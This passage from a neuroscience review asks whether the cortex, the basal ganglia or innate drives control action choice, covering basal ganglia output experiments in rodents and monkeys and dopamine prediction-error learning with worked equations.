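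The training rule changed the connections in tiny steps, with a learning rate of 0.00005, but the frozen network it produced adjusted its choices as if the learning rate were orders of magnitude higher. Like people, the network adjusted faster when the chances of reward were unstable. In a classic experiment by Harlow, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After many such pairs, they needed only one try with a new pair to know which object was right. The network learned to do the same from images, although only 14 of 50 training runs reached the top level of performance.

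The simulations also suggest how the cortex might affect the dopamine signal that trains it. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, one of two targets earned a monkey juice, and the targets occasionally swapped roles. Once the monkey had discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine cells responded to the other as though its value had changed too, before the monkey had tried it. The model reproduces this because dopamine signals the difference between actual and predicted reward, and the trained network supplies the prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore predict that inactivating the prefrontal cortex or the connected parts of the striatum would remove this kind of inference from the dopamine signal.

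Byrnes could say that dopamine built the whole system, and that the network learned to pursue whatever the reward signal had favoured in training. Someone who thinks the cortex is in charge could reply that after training the network learns and chooses with its connections frozen, and supplies the predictions that dopamine depends on. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first emphasises the training period and the second emphasises what happens afterwards.

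If innate circuits changed what they reward, the network's response would depend on how it detects reward. In the main version of the model, the network receives a number at every step for the reward it just got. If juice stopped being rewarding, that number would fall and the frozen network would soon choose something else, so it would still be following the reward function. But Wang and colleagues point out that the taste of juice could replace the number as the network's signal of reward. A network that relied on taste would keep working for juice after the reward had gone, at least until dopamine had retrained it. The simulations don't show which network is more like a brain. They also don't separate the cortex from subcortical regions, because the "prefrontal" network includes parts of the striatum and thalamus.

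### Competing loops without a chief

Cisek doubts that choosing is a single job that one part of the brain could do. He begins with very early animals. An animal short of nutrients filters water if there is food nearby and swims off if there isn't. Filtering uses up the local food, so the animal eventually moves on, and eating reduces the hunger that started the sequence. Each action tends to remove the condition that caused it, and the loop between filtering and local food runs inside the larger loop between eating and hunger. In Cisek's account, evolution kept extending such loops further into the world. A late example is a monkey's threat posture, which works through another monkey's predictable reaction.

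Different loops also need different ways of choosing. An animal with a predator on each side can get away from both by fleeing in the average of the two escape directions. But if it heads for the average position of two pieces of food, it misses both, so the cells for one target must suppress the cells for the other, as they already do in the lamprey's midbrain.

Cisek thinks that in a monkey or a person, the cortex prepares several possible actions at once, and they compete while information about hunger, ripeness or effort favours one or another. If a tree has several fruits, the basal ganglia may determine whether the animal walks or reaches, while cells in the cortical areas for reaching determine which fruit it reaches for. The recordings in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) are consistent with such a system. Several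 parts of the brain would then help select the action even when the animal picks a single apple, which is why Cisek says the brain has many selection mechanisms that evolved in different circuits, rather than a decision-making system.

This is less egalitarian than it sounds, because Cisek puts the hypothalamus at the top. The two claims are compatible if hunger determines that fruit matters but not which fruit to take. But Cisek is still hard to cite in support of the view that no part of the brain has a special position.

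Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, defend the more radical arrangement, which they call a heterarchy. Several controllers act on the same mechanism and none is above the rest, whereas in a hierarchy each controller is controlled by a higher one, up to a single controller at the top. Most of their examples are bacteria and enzymes. These show that an organism can survive without a top controller, but a brain with billions of cells could still have evolved one.

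### Emotion and cognition in the same circuits

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa objects to an assumption the other views tend to share, that the brain has one set of parts for wanting and feeling and another for thinking. He argues in *The Entangled Brain* that neither emotion nor any other mental faculty can be located in a single place in the brain. Brain regions form temporary coalitions, and what a region contributes depends on which others it is working with.

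Suppose a jogger hears a dog bark. The sound raises her heart rate and draws her attention to the dog. When she sees that it is behind a fence, her heart slows down. Her alarm influenced what she looked at, which then changed how alarmed she was. The same brain regions may have taken part in both the emotional step and the cognitive one, and Pessoa thinks researchers should study the whole circuit. In an article also called *The Entangled Brain* (2023), he supports this view with three principles of brain organisation: anatomical connections are extremely widespread, distant regions coordinate their activity, and circuits, rather than single regions, perform functions.

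If this is right, the question of whether the cortex serves the subcortex is badly posed, because neither is a unit with a purpose of its own. Brain imaging offers some support. According to *The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions*, researchers increasingly reject a categorical difference between emotion and cognition, partly because the two overlap in brain scans. However, the smallest area that an ordinary scan can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so separate populations of cells could easily appear to overlap. The hypothalamus contains a variety of cell types, which is a reason to expect that some are specialized, even if they always work with others.

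Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard, in *Not Every Thing Must Go*, agree that cognitive neuroscience needs considerable revision but worry that Pessoa's more radical proposals could be counterproductive. Their worry seems reasonable for the question of control. In Guo's experiment, shining light on one patch of cortex stopped mice from reaching but left their chewing and grooming intact. The experiment thus found a contribution specific to that patch, despite the brain's entanglement.

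### The thermostat test

Another argument that no part is in charge is purely logical. The cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus form a closed loop, so calling one part the controller only reflects a choice of where to start tracing the loop. *On the Nature of Functional Differentiation* explains that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who introduced the idea of heterarchy, had circular causes of this kind in mind.

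A closed loop can still have one part that mostly determines where it settles, so the argument fails as a general claim. In a heated room, the temperature switches the thermostat, the thermostat switches the furnace, and the furnace changes the temperature. If someone turns the dial from 18 to 21 degrees, the room settles at about 21. If someone installs a furnace with half the power, the room warms more slowly but settles at the same temperature, unless the furnace is too weak for the weather. The thermostat, not the furnace, holds the set point, the value to which the loop returns, even though the thermostat is small and could never heat the room by itself.

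But someone can also control the room's temperature without touching the dial, by putting a candle under the thermostat, which keeps the furnace off and leaves the room cold. The hypothalamus could be in a similar position if, as Byrnes proposes, it gets much of its information from learned predictors, because whatever shapes those predictors would have some control over the result.

Defenders of the no-chief view can also deny that brains have dials. Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, note that researchers have looked for brain mechanisms that defend specific values of key bodily variables and have found little evidence of them. They favour "balance points", which emerge from several processes that act on one another. The difference is easy to see in a modified room. Suppose the furnace produces heat in proportion to the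 gap between the dial setting $S$ and the room temperature $T$, with strength $k$, while the room loses heat in proportion to the gap between $T$ and the outside temperature $T_o$, with strength $h$. The two flows balance when

$T = \dfrac{kS + hT_o}{k + h}$

If the dial is set to 20 degrees, the outside temperature $T_o$ is 0, and $k$ is nine times $h$, the room settles at 18 degrees. Turning the dial up by one degree then warms the room by 0.9 degrees, while a one-degree rise outside warms it by only 0.1. If $k$ and $h$ are equal, the dial and the weather have equal influence and the room settles at 10 degrees, although no part of the system stores that value.

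Control of a loop is therefore a matter of degree, and an experimenter can measure it by changing one part, letting the loop settle, and seeing how far the result has moved. For example, genetic damage to the leptin pathway greatly raises the weight at which a person's body settles, even though the person's cortex can still learn that obesity is harmful. This suggests that the circuits that respond to leptin have a large share of the control over body weight, but it doesn't show that they have a large share in other decisions, such as the choice of a career. If the prefrontal cortex can shift the level at which a drive settles, its role is closer to setting the drive's target than to carrying it out.

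The three views lead to different expectations on four points. The addiction row is the most speculative because it extends theories that researchers developed mainly to explain other things.

| | The cortex serves innate drives | The cortex directs | No part is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the action? | The cortex proposes; subcortical circuits score and release | Prefrontal goals decide the competition, except where habit is enough | Different circuits settle different parts of the choice |
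| Where does value come from? | Innate rewards, extended by learned predictions | Mostly learned models and current goals in the cortex, which also shape dopamine signals | Several loops together, depending on bodily state and situation |
| Can drives be overruled? | Only by another drive, or by a learned motive that grew out of one | Yes, if the person keeps a goal active and strong enough | Sometimes; the winner varies with the situation |
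| What is addiction? | A drug produces a false teaching signal, and the cortex plans around it | A goal has become too weak to beat a habit or craving | Many loops have settled into a harmful balance, with no single faulty part |

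## Do the basal ganglia choose actions or only release them?

The basal ganglia are the obvious candidate for a subcortical structure that picks an animal's actions, because nearly all of the cortex feeds into them and their output can suppress movement circuits. They could choose an action by comparing the options from other regions and letting one through. They could release an action that the cortex has already chosen, and perhaps set its speed. Or they could instruct, by helping to specify the movement itself. The textbook account combines choosing with releasing. Recent experiments on mice challenge that account, because the output of the basal ganglia carries more detail than a gate needs and often rises when a simple gate would require it to fall.

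### How a pause can make a choice

Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, puts the constant firing rate of the output cells at about 30 spikes a second in rodents and 60 in primates. Two pathways from the striatum change this rate. The direct pathway inhibits the output cells in a single step, which disinhibits the movement circuits and releases a movement. The indirect pathway takes more steps: its striatal cells inhibit the external part of the globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that excites the output cells. When the external pallidum fires less, the subthalamic nucleus becomes more active, the output cells fire faster, and the movement circuits are harder to activate. Dopamine favours the direct pathway over the indirect one.

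Much of the evidence for the pause came from studies of eye movements. In the early 1980s, Okihide Hikosaka and Robert Wurtz found that output cells in monkeys' basal ganglia stopped firing just before the eyes jumped to a target. As they stopped, the cells they inhibit in the superior colliculus became active.

In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia act as a central switch between brain systems that compete to control the body. Every vertebrate has to resolve this competition, because many parts of the brain can try to trigger actions at once, but an animal has only one mouth and one set of legs. A central switch needs fewer connections than a network in which the systems inhibit one another directly. For 20 systems, direct inhibition would take 380 connections, one in each direction between every pair, while a switch would take 40, one to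 and one from each system.

In the model, each proposed action reaches the striatum with a salience, a single number for how strongly the situation calls for it. The direct pathway inhibits the output cells for that action alone, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the output cells for every action. A much simplified version, with invented numbers, is

$y_i = \max\left(0,\; 30 + 20\sum_j s_j - 90\,s_i\right)$

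where $s_i$ is the salience of action $i$, the sum runs over all the competing actions, and $y_i$ is the firing rate of the output cells that hold action $i$ back. Suppose an action can go ahead only if $y_i$ is below 5. A mouse is eating in the open, with some inclination to groom and a slight one to flee, when a shadow passes overhead.

| Action | Salience before | Output before | Salience after | Output after |
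|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 16 |
| Groom | 0.4 | 18 | 0.4 | 34 |
| Flee | 0.2 | 36 | 1.0 | 0 |

The mouse stops eating, although it is as hungry as before, because the shadow has raised the total and therefore the threshold for every action. Some of the output cells also fire faster than their resting rate of 30, which is consistent with the model because, in the model, not all of them have to pause.

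The formula doesn't describe how to chew or run. The circuit does choose, in the sense that it compares the options and no other region has to determine the winner in advance, but other regions supply the numbers it compares. If the cortex had already settled on fleeing, and sent 1.0 for that and almost nothing for the other actions, the same circuit would only be releasing the action. Anatomy therefore can't show whether the circuit is choosing or releasing. That depends on whether the competition between actions is still unresolved when it reaches the striatum.

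Some of the best evidence for an open competition comes from *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* (Li and Jin, 2023). Li and Jin trained mice to press a left lever if the levers came back after 2 seconds and a right lever if they came back after 8. On long trials, the mice started near the left lever and crossed over at about 4 seconds. Of the output cells that changed their firing, 48% slowed steadily during the wait and 27% sped up, and the difference between the two groups closely matched the mouse's current preference. In surprise trials of 16 seconds, some mice stayed on the right and others went back to the left, and the firing of both groups of cells differed accordingly, so the cells weren't simply keeping time.

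But a mouse that has walked over to a lever has probably already chosen it, so the cortex could have made the decision and passed it on. Li and Jin got better evidence by manipulating the striatum. Exciting the direct pathway strengthened the current choice, and inhibiting it made choices worse. Choices improved when they briefly inhibited the cells of the indirect pathway but got worse when they destroyed those cells. If that pathway were simply a brake, both should have had the same effect, so Li and Jin propose that it contains two circuits with opposite effects on the output. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors* describes another finding that complicates the picture of an accelerator and a brake. In mice that had learned to press a lever four times in a row, cells of both pathways fired at the start and end of the sequence.

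### Gating what stays in mind

The same circuit might control thoughts as well as movements. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* (Helie, Chakravarthy and Moustafa, 2013) reviews a model by Michael Frank in which a stimulus activates the premotor cortex, but too weakly to produce a response until the basal ganglia release it. In 2006, Randall O'Reilly and Frank applied this idea to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once.

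Working memory has to protect its contents from distraction but replace them when something important arrives. In one task O'Reilly and Frank used, the model sees a stream of digits and letters. After a 1, it should respond to an A followed directly by an X, and after a 2, to a B followed directly by a Y. The model therefore has to remember the digit across any number of letters while replacing each letter with the next. Separate patches of its prefrontal cortex hold the digit and the letter, and the basal ganglia gate each patch separately. When the striatal cells for a patch fire, new input overwrites what the patch holds. Otherwise, the patch keeps its contents. Using a signal that stands in for dopamine, the model gradually learns when these cells should fire.

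Separate gates would explain how the brain could replace a subgoal, such as the next chess move, without losing the strategy behind it, a question Miller and Cohen left open. In this scheme, the basal ganglia determine when a memory changes, and the cortex and the senses determine what goes into it. That counts as releasing, but the timing matters, just as a student who writes down the wrong parts of a good lecture will still do badly in the exam. However, a model that learns the task shows only that such a circuit could work, and most experiments on basal ganglia output have measured movement rather than memory.

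### Movement without the output signal

If the output cells act as a brake, silencing them should make movements easier to start and perhaps harder to stop. Desmurget and Turner tested this in two monkeys in *Motor sequences and the basal ganglia* (2010). They used an injected drug to silence the part of the internal pallidum that deals with movement. The monkeys had practised one sequence of four reaches until it was automatic, and they also performed random sequences. With that part of the pallidum silenced, each reach was slower and less accurate, to virtually the same degree in both kinds of sequence, and the monkeys kept the benefit of their practice.

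The monkeys kept reaching for the right targets in the right order, which would be hard to explain if this part of the pallidum had been choosing between them. They did have targets on a screen to guide them, and the other output nucleus was still working. But surgeons who treat Parkinson's disease sometimes destroy the same area in people, with few harmful effects on movement, although some patients with pallidal damage lose the initiative to act. Desmurget and Turner's result suggests that the pallidum contributes to vigor, the speed and force of a movement, and to its accuracy.

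Thura and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when the animal is still deciding. They recorded from 736 cells in the frontal cortex and pallidum of two monkeys during a guessing game. Fifteen tokens start in a central circle and jump, one every 200 milliseconds, to a circle on the left or the right. The monkey has to move a cursor to the circle that will end up with more tokens. It can answer before the last jump, and the remaining tokens then move faster, so a quick guess saves time. If seven of the first ten tokens have jumped to the right, the right-hand circle needs only one of the last five to win, so its chance of winning is 31 in 32.

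Activity in the prefrontal cortex followed this changing evidence and almost nothing else. Activity in the pallidum followed urgency, the growing pressure to decide as time passes, and was unrelated to the evidence until the monkey committed to a choice. Activity in the premotor and motor cortex reflected both. Thura and colleagues explain this with a model in which the monkey commits when evidence multiplied by urgency reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the evidence stays at 0.25, the monkey waits until urgency reaches 4. If urgency rises twice as fast, the monkey commits in half the time.

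On this account, the pallidum affects the accuracy of a decision, because a hurried monkey makes more mistakes, but it doesn't favour left or right. Under the switch model, however, activity in the basal ganglia should reflect the competition before it ends. The pallidal sample was fairly small, at 107 cells, but the difference from the cortex remained when the researchers used the same number of cells from every region. They didn't record from the striatum, so the options could still have been compared there.

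### Pauses, bursts and two results that conflict

Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, found that basal ganglia output changes within a movement, whereas an on-off gate would need to change only when the movement starts and stops. They recorded 646 output cells in 17 mice that reached through a slit for a food pellet, grasped it, pulled it back and handled it. They divided the task into nine short periods and found that 72% of the cells slowed down in at least one period and 88% sped up in at least one. Most cells did both. For example, a cell might pause while the mouse reached and fire faster while the mouse handled the food.

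These changes accompanied individual movements rather than the whole sequence. When a mouse reached twice in quick succession, the reaching pattern occurred twice. When it gave up before getting to the pellet, some cells that normally paused as the paw came back kept firing. Falasconi and colleagues also found pairs in which an output cell inhibited a midbrain cell, which became active while the output cell paused. The two cells didn't always change at the same moment, so the researchers suspect that the drive for the movement comes from elsewhere, including the cortex, and that the pause permits the movement.

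Whether such detailed permission amounts to instruction depends on how specific the cortical drive to these brainstem cells is. If the cortex excites only the cells needed for a movement, the basal ganglia can permit or disrupt that movement but do not specify it. If the cortex excites all the cells at once, the basal ganglia determine the movement by releasing some cells and not others. No one has yet measured how specific this drive is while the output cells are pausing.

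To test cause and effect, Falasconi and colleagues used light to activate output cells just after a cue to press a lever. The mice pressed later or not at all, and longer extra firing caused longer delays. This evidence supports the classic view that output suppresses movement, and adds that it does so movement by movement.

Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, report nearly the opposite. Their mice reached for drops of water, and overall output activity rose during the reach. When Ruan and Yin silenced the output cells for four seconds, the mice mostly stopped reaching. When they activated the cells, the mice reached faster and succeeded just as often. A 12.5-millisecond pulse of silencing light was enough to abort a reach on its way out, although mice that were already grasping or pulling back were less affected. An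 activating pulse of the same length sped the paw up and changed its path without changing the order of movements. Ruan and Yin say their findings contradict a recent report by Falasconi and colleagues that activating these cells impairs reaching.

Both teams found that more cells increased their firing than decreased it during most of the reach, so the recordings don't conflict. The teams disagree about what happens when an experimenter adds activity, but their experiments differed. Falasconi and colleagues activated either the cells that connect to a forelimb area in the lower brainstem or an excitatory input to the output nucleus, before mice pressed a lever. Ruan and Yin activated output cells more generally, on both sides of the brain, in mice that were reaching for water. The obvious next step is to try both manipulations in both tasks.

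The aborted reach may be weaker evidence against the classic model than it seems. In that model, a selective pause releases one action while other output cells hold the rest back. Silencing all the output cells would also release competing actions, including movements that pull the arm the other way. The size of the effect is also puzzling, because a cell that fires 30 times a second loses, on average, less than half a spike in 12.5 milliseconds. Either the downstream circuits are extremely sensitive to the combined output of many cells, or the cells stayed silent after the light went off.

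The classic model has more trouble with the faster reaches, because extra inhibition should not speed a movement up. Ruan and Yin checked whether the stimulated cells might simply be silencing their neighbours, by using a drug to raise activity across the whole nucleus, and the mice still reached faster. Their own tentative explanation is that the output controls how quickly a motor command fades. If a command $x$ builds up from an input $u$ and leaks away at a rate $\lambda$, then

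$\dfrac{dx}{dt} = u - \lambda x$

and the command levels off at $u/\lambda$. Halving the leak doubles the final command, so the paw moves faster although nothing has changed in the input. Increasing the leak makes the command collapse. If extra output reduces the leak and a pause increases it, both results follow. Ruan and Yin call this speculative, and they did not measure a leak. But it would make the basal ganglia a regulator of movements in progress, which is a good deal more than a gate.

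Newer recordings also point to continuous control. *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output* (Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from rats that ran for several metres and also made forelimb movements of 3 to 10 centimetres. In both tasks, the firing of output cells mainly followed position and velocity, and the range of firing rates rescaled to fit the task. A given firing rate therefore corresponds to very different speeds in the two tasks, so a circuit that received it would need other information to set the speed.

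### Cells for pushing and cells for pulling

The striatum seems to contain even more specific information than the output. Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, trained mice to push or pull on a fixed joystick, so that the two actions used much the same muscles in slightly different proportions. They identified groups of 4 to 11 striatal cells whose activity distinguished a push from a pull, then used patterned light to activate just those cells while the mouse was already pushing or pulling.

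Activating the push cells strengthened pushes but not pulls, and activating the pull cells strengthened only pulls. A general boost to vigor would have strengthened both. Cells of the indirect pathway also strengthened the action they matched, although in the classic account they oppose movement. Mice with a mutation that impairs learning in the striatum couldn't work out which action earned a reward, yet their striatal cells distinguished the two actions as well as those of normal mice. The cells may therefore get the distinction from their inputs, perhaps from the cortex. Because the light came on only after a push or pull had begun, the experiment leaves open whether activating a few striatal cells could start one or turn a pull into a push.

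Earlier experiments had trouble telling whether a region chooses an action or specifies its movement, because they compared very different actions. If a mouse licks on some trials and reaches on others, striatal activity will differ whether the striatum picks the action or helps to shape it. Park, Polidoro and colleagues (2025) realised in *Conjoint specification of action by neocortex and striatum* that similar actions make a better test. Janelia (2025), the research institute where they did the work, gives the example of a book and a cup side by side on a table. Picking up the book is a different choice from picking up the cup, but almost the same movement. So activity should differ considerably between the two cases in a region that chooses, but be nearly the same in a region that specifies the movement.

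The mice in this experiment reached for a joystick in one of two nearby positions and pulled it against different forces. Similar movements came with similar activity in both the motor cortex and the striatum, as we would expect if the striatum helps specify movements. Park and colleagues conclude that the two regions shape the movement together. The result is evidence against the view that the striatum acts as a switch, at least for reaching. But it comes from recordings, and activity in a region can reflect a movement in detail without influencing it.

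Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, have causal evidence from a different loop. While mice weighed up evidence for left and right, the researchers inhibited either the direct or the indirect pathway in the dorsomedial striatum, a region more involved in decisions than in limb movements, and recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex. The two pathways had opposite effects on cells that represent the accumulated evidence, and the direction depended on which side each cell favoured. In effect, the striatum could shift the cortex's tally of evidence towards left or right. The classic account predicts that cortical activity as a whole should fall when the direct pathway is inhibited and rise when the indirect one is, but the researchers did not find this.

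If so, the striatum can intervene while a decision is still open. Thura and colleagues' pallidal recordings gave no reason to expect this, but the two studies used different species and different loops, and both may be right. The basal ganglia could set the speed of decisions about reaching and bias which option is chosen in other decisions. Even here, though, the cingulate cells still represent the evidence, so the striatum is adjusting a running total held in the cortex.

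Evidence from people is weaker. *The Hippocampus Preorders Movements for Skilled Action Sequences*, a brain imaging study, found that the striatum became active when people performed learned finger sequences, but nothing in its activity distinguished one sequence from another. This is not strong evidence against the idea that the striatum specifies sequences, because the push and pull cells in mice are mixed too finely for an ordinary scan to separate.

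### Skills that depend on the striatum

The clearest case of the striatum doing more than releasing actions comes from Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Over weeks of practice, each rat developed its own odd routine of movements that filled the gap. Normal rats needed about 18,600 attempts on average to master the task. Rats without the sensorimotor part of the striatum hadn't mastered it after 30,000, and some still hadn't after 60,000.

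When the researchers silenced the motor cortical cells that connect to the striatum, untrained rats couldn't learn the task, but trained rats performed it as before. The method reached only about half of those cells, but the laboratory had already found that trained rats keep the skill after losing their motor cortex. By contrast, silencing the cells that connect the thalamus to the striatum made trained rats go back to ordinary lever presses. So in this task, the motor cortex trains subcortical circuits, which then hold the details of the movement.

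This reverses the usual division of labour, but it does little to support the view that innate drives are in charge. Byrnes counts the striatum as part of the brain's learning system, and these rats had learned their routines from scratch. The reversal also doesn't hold for every skill. In Guo's experiment, trained mice could not reach for a pellet while the light silenced their sensorimotor cortex. Grasping a small object probably requires the cortex in a way that pressing a lever does not.

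Rats that lost the sensorimotor striatum still made natural movements such as walking, grooming and rearing normally, according to Neuroscience News' *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills*. In the study it reports, Kiah Hardcastle, Ölveczky and colleagues recorded from the same region in intact rats. Its activity followed the details of movement both when the rats performed the learned task and when they wandered freely, but in two quite different patterns. Ölveczky thinks the circuits downstream respond only to the pattern seen during the learned task. Hardcastle suggests that the basal ganglia can't switch their signals off entirely, so they shift to a pattern that has no effect.

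Much of the evidence in this area should therefore be read with caution, because striatal cells can closely track a movement even when the animal would move the same way without them. Park and colleagues' recordings, and those that relate output to position and velocity, need support from experiments that interfere with the cells.

### Thirty thousand output cells

The shortage of output cells, noted earlier for the mouse forelimb, also limits how much the basal ganglia could specify. In one hemisphere of a rat's brain, the striatum has about 2.8 million cells, nearly a hundred times as many as the two output nuclei, which have about 30,000 between them. The signal then has to spread out again, and Humphries estimated from mouse tracing data that each cell in the main output nucleus has between 13 and 154 target cells to control.

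If output cells could only be on or off, each would carry one bit at any moment, and 30,000 of them would carry less than four kilobytes. That is ample for naming an action. Just 100 on-off cells have about $10^{30}$ possible patterns. The difficulty is that a small number of cells can't control a much larger number independently. Suppose two output cells, with firing rates $a_1$ and $a_2$, connect to three targets. The first inhibits the targets with strengths 2, 1 and 0, and the second with strengths 0, 1 and 2. The targets then receive inhibition of

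$(2a_1,\;\; a_1 + a_2,\;\; 2a_2)$

The middle value is always the average of the outer two. The output cells can suppress all three targets, or mainly the left or right one, but no combination of firing rates suppresses only the middle one. A controller like this can select from a large repertoire if the repertoire fits its wiring, but the circuits it controls have to supply everything else.

Humphries thinks the output cells work like the sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk. Each cell's connections define a fixed pattern of inhibition across its targets, and its firing rate sets the strength of that pattern. A few cells can combine their patterns to produce many different results, but only if their firing rates can rise as well as fall. In eye movements, 40 output cells could control a grid of 400 gaze positions if each cell inhibited a whole row or column. Pausing one row cell and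 one column cell would release the position where they cross. If a second target lay in the same column, the eyes might be pulled toward both, and the cell for the second target's row would have to fire faster to prevent this. On this view, the increases in firing that Falasconi's and Ruan's teams observed are part of the signal.

Humphries also simulated a patch of cortex with 200 units, which received input from 20 thalamic units controlled by only five basal ganglia output cells. Different combinations of output sent the cortical activity along different paths, even though the rest of the input stayed the same. In a real brain, different paths could correspond to different arm movements. The output would then determine which movement occurred without describing it. Humphries says the theory is neutral on whether the basal ganglia select actions or specify them. But it suggests that the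 two are harder to tell apart than people in the debate assume, because the same change in output could switch from one action to another or adjust the one in progress.

Researchers could test the theory with existing recordings. If the wiring is as varied as Humphries expects, only one combination of firing rates produces a given pattern of inhibition, so each output cell should fire almost identically whenever an animal repeats a movement exactly. He knows of no study that has measured this properly. If the firing varies a lot, either the theory is wrong or many output cells are redundant, which would make the bottleneck even narrower than the cell counts suggest.

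### The missing experiment

A direct test would impose the output pattern for one action while the animal was preparing another. Researchers could record a mouse's basal ganglia output cells as it pushed and as it pulled, then replay the push pattern in the same cells just before a pull. If the basal ganglia only release actions, the pull should fail or start late. If they choose actions, the mouse should push instead, as long as the two actions were still competing. If they specify the movement, the force should shift part of the way towards a push. Recording from the motor cortex at the same time would show whether it had already committed to the pull. A push would be much stronger evidence of subcortical control if the cortex had committed to the pull than if its activity still favoured neither action.

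Falasconi and colleagues considered such selective experiments impossible in the output nucleus, because cells with different responses sit side by side deep in the brain. But Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues have since used an implanted lens to activate chosen cells in the striatum, one small group at a time. Ruan and Yin have used a similar lens to watch 315 individual output cells during reaching. Nobody has yet combined the two methods in the output nucleus.

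## Where does the dopamine signal get its values?

Dopamine changes the strength of connections from the cortex to the striatum, so over time it affects which actions the basal ganglia release. The cells that supply this dopamine are in the midbrain, and most of them respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If that expectation comes from the cortex, the cortex has some control over its own training, and dopamine is not a plain case of a subcortical structure controlling what the rest of the brain learns.

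### The prediction error, step by step

Splitting off the first reward in the formula for value, the expected sum of future rewards, gives a rule that links one moment to the next:

$V(\text{now}) = E[\,r + \gamma V(\text{next})\,]$

Here $r$ is the reward that arrives between the two moments, and $\gamma$ is again the number that makes later rewards count for less. If the animal's estimates are right, the two sides agree on average. When they don't agree, the gap is the reward prediction error:

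$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$

A positive $\delta$ means that things have turned out better than expected. The animal then corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, called the learning rate:

$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$

This method is called temporal difference learning because it compares predictions from two successive times. It lets the animal correct an estimate immediately, without waiting for the final outcome. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn.

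Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits through a pause and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the period before it has a value of about 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\gamma$ be 1, $\alpha$ be 0.5 and every estimate start at 0.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
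| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11 (no juice) | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, and it raises the value of the pause from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the juice is half expected, and the start of the pause now produces a positive error, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. By the tenth trial almost the whole error occurs at the light. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1.

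*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine cells in monkeys behave in much the same way. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the cells' firing dropped well below its usual rate at the time the juice would have come. That was more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the moment, so some part of the brain must have been keeping time.

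Between 55 and 80% of the cells responded this way, and their responses to a piece of apple and a drop of juice were similar. Their signal therefore indicates how much better or worse things are than expected, but not what the animal has received. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

Later experiments show that the dopamine signal causes learning, which the recordings alone don't show. If a light already predicts food perfectly and researchers add a sound to it, rats learn almost nothing about the sound. According to the formula, the food is worth 1 and the rat expects 1, so there is no error to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the dopamine cells of rats in this situation, and the rats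 then learned about the second cue. Other researchers have produced the opposite effect by inhibiting the cells, as though a reward had been disappointing.

### Three terms, and possibly three sources

To compute $\delta$, a dopamine cell needs the reward, the value of the new situation and the value of the old one. In the 1997 model, different areas of the cortex send the change in value to the midbrain, where dopamine cells add it to a separate reward signal. This wiring was an assumption that the recordings did not test.

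Three events can help identify what each part of the brain contributes. The dopamine response to juice that nothing predicted depends on $r$. The response to a cue depends mostly on $V(\text{next})$, and the dip after a missing reward depends on $V(\text{now})$. If silencing a region changes the last two responses but not the first, that region probably supplies values rather than rewards.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) did this experiment on the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. Thirsty mice learned that one odour usually led to water. When the researchers silenced the accumbens with a drug, the dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the predicted water became much larger. The response to unpredicted water didn't change. For example, if the water had a value of 1 and the odour led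 the mouse to expect 0.9, the prediction error would normally be 0.1. Removing the expectation would raise it to 1.

The more surprising result came from untrained mice. Campbell and colleagues used light to activate accumbens cells that carry the D1 dopamine receptor, the type that forms the direct pathway elsewhere in the striatum. They treated the activity of these cells as an artificial value and varied its pattern. When the activity began abruptly, dopamine cells fired a burst, and when it stopped, their firing dipped. When the activity rose gradually and then stopped, the main response was the dip at the end. The dopamine cells therefore responded to changes in the artificial value, as the formula requires, even though the mice had no chance to learn this response.

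The match extends to a detail that a simple detector of change would miss. If a value stays at $v$ and no reward arrives, the error is

$\delta = \gamma v - v = -(1-\gamma)\,v$

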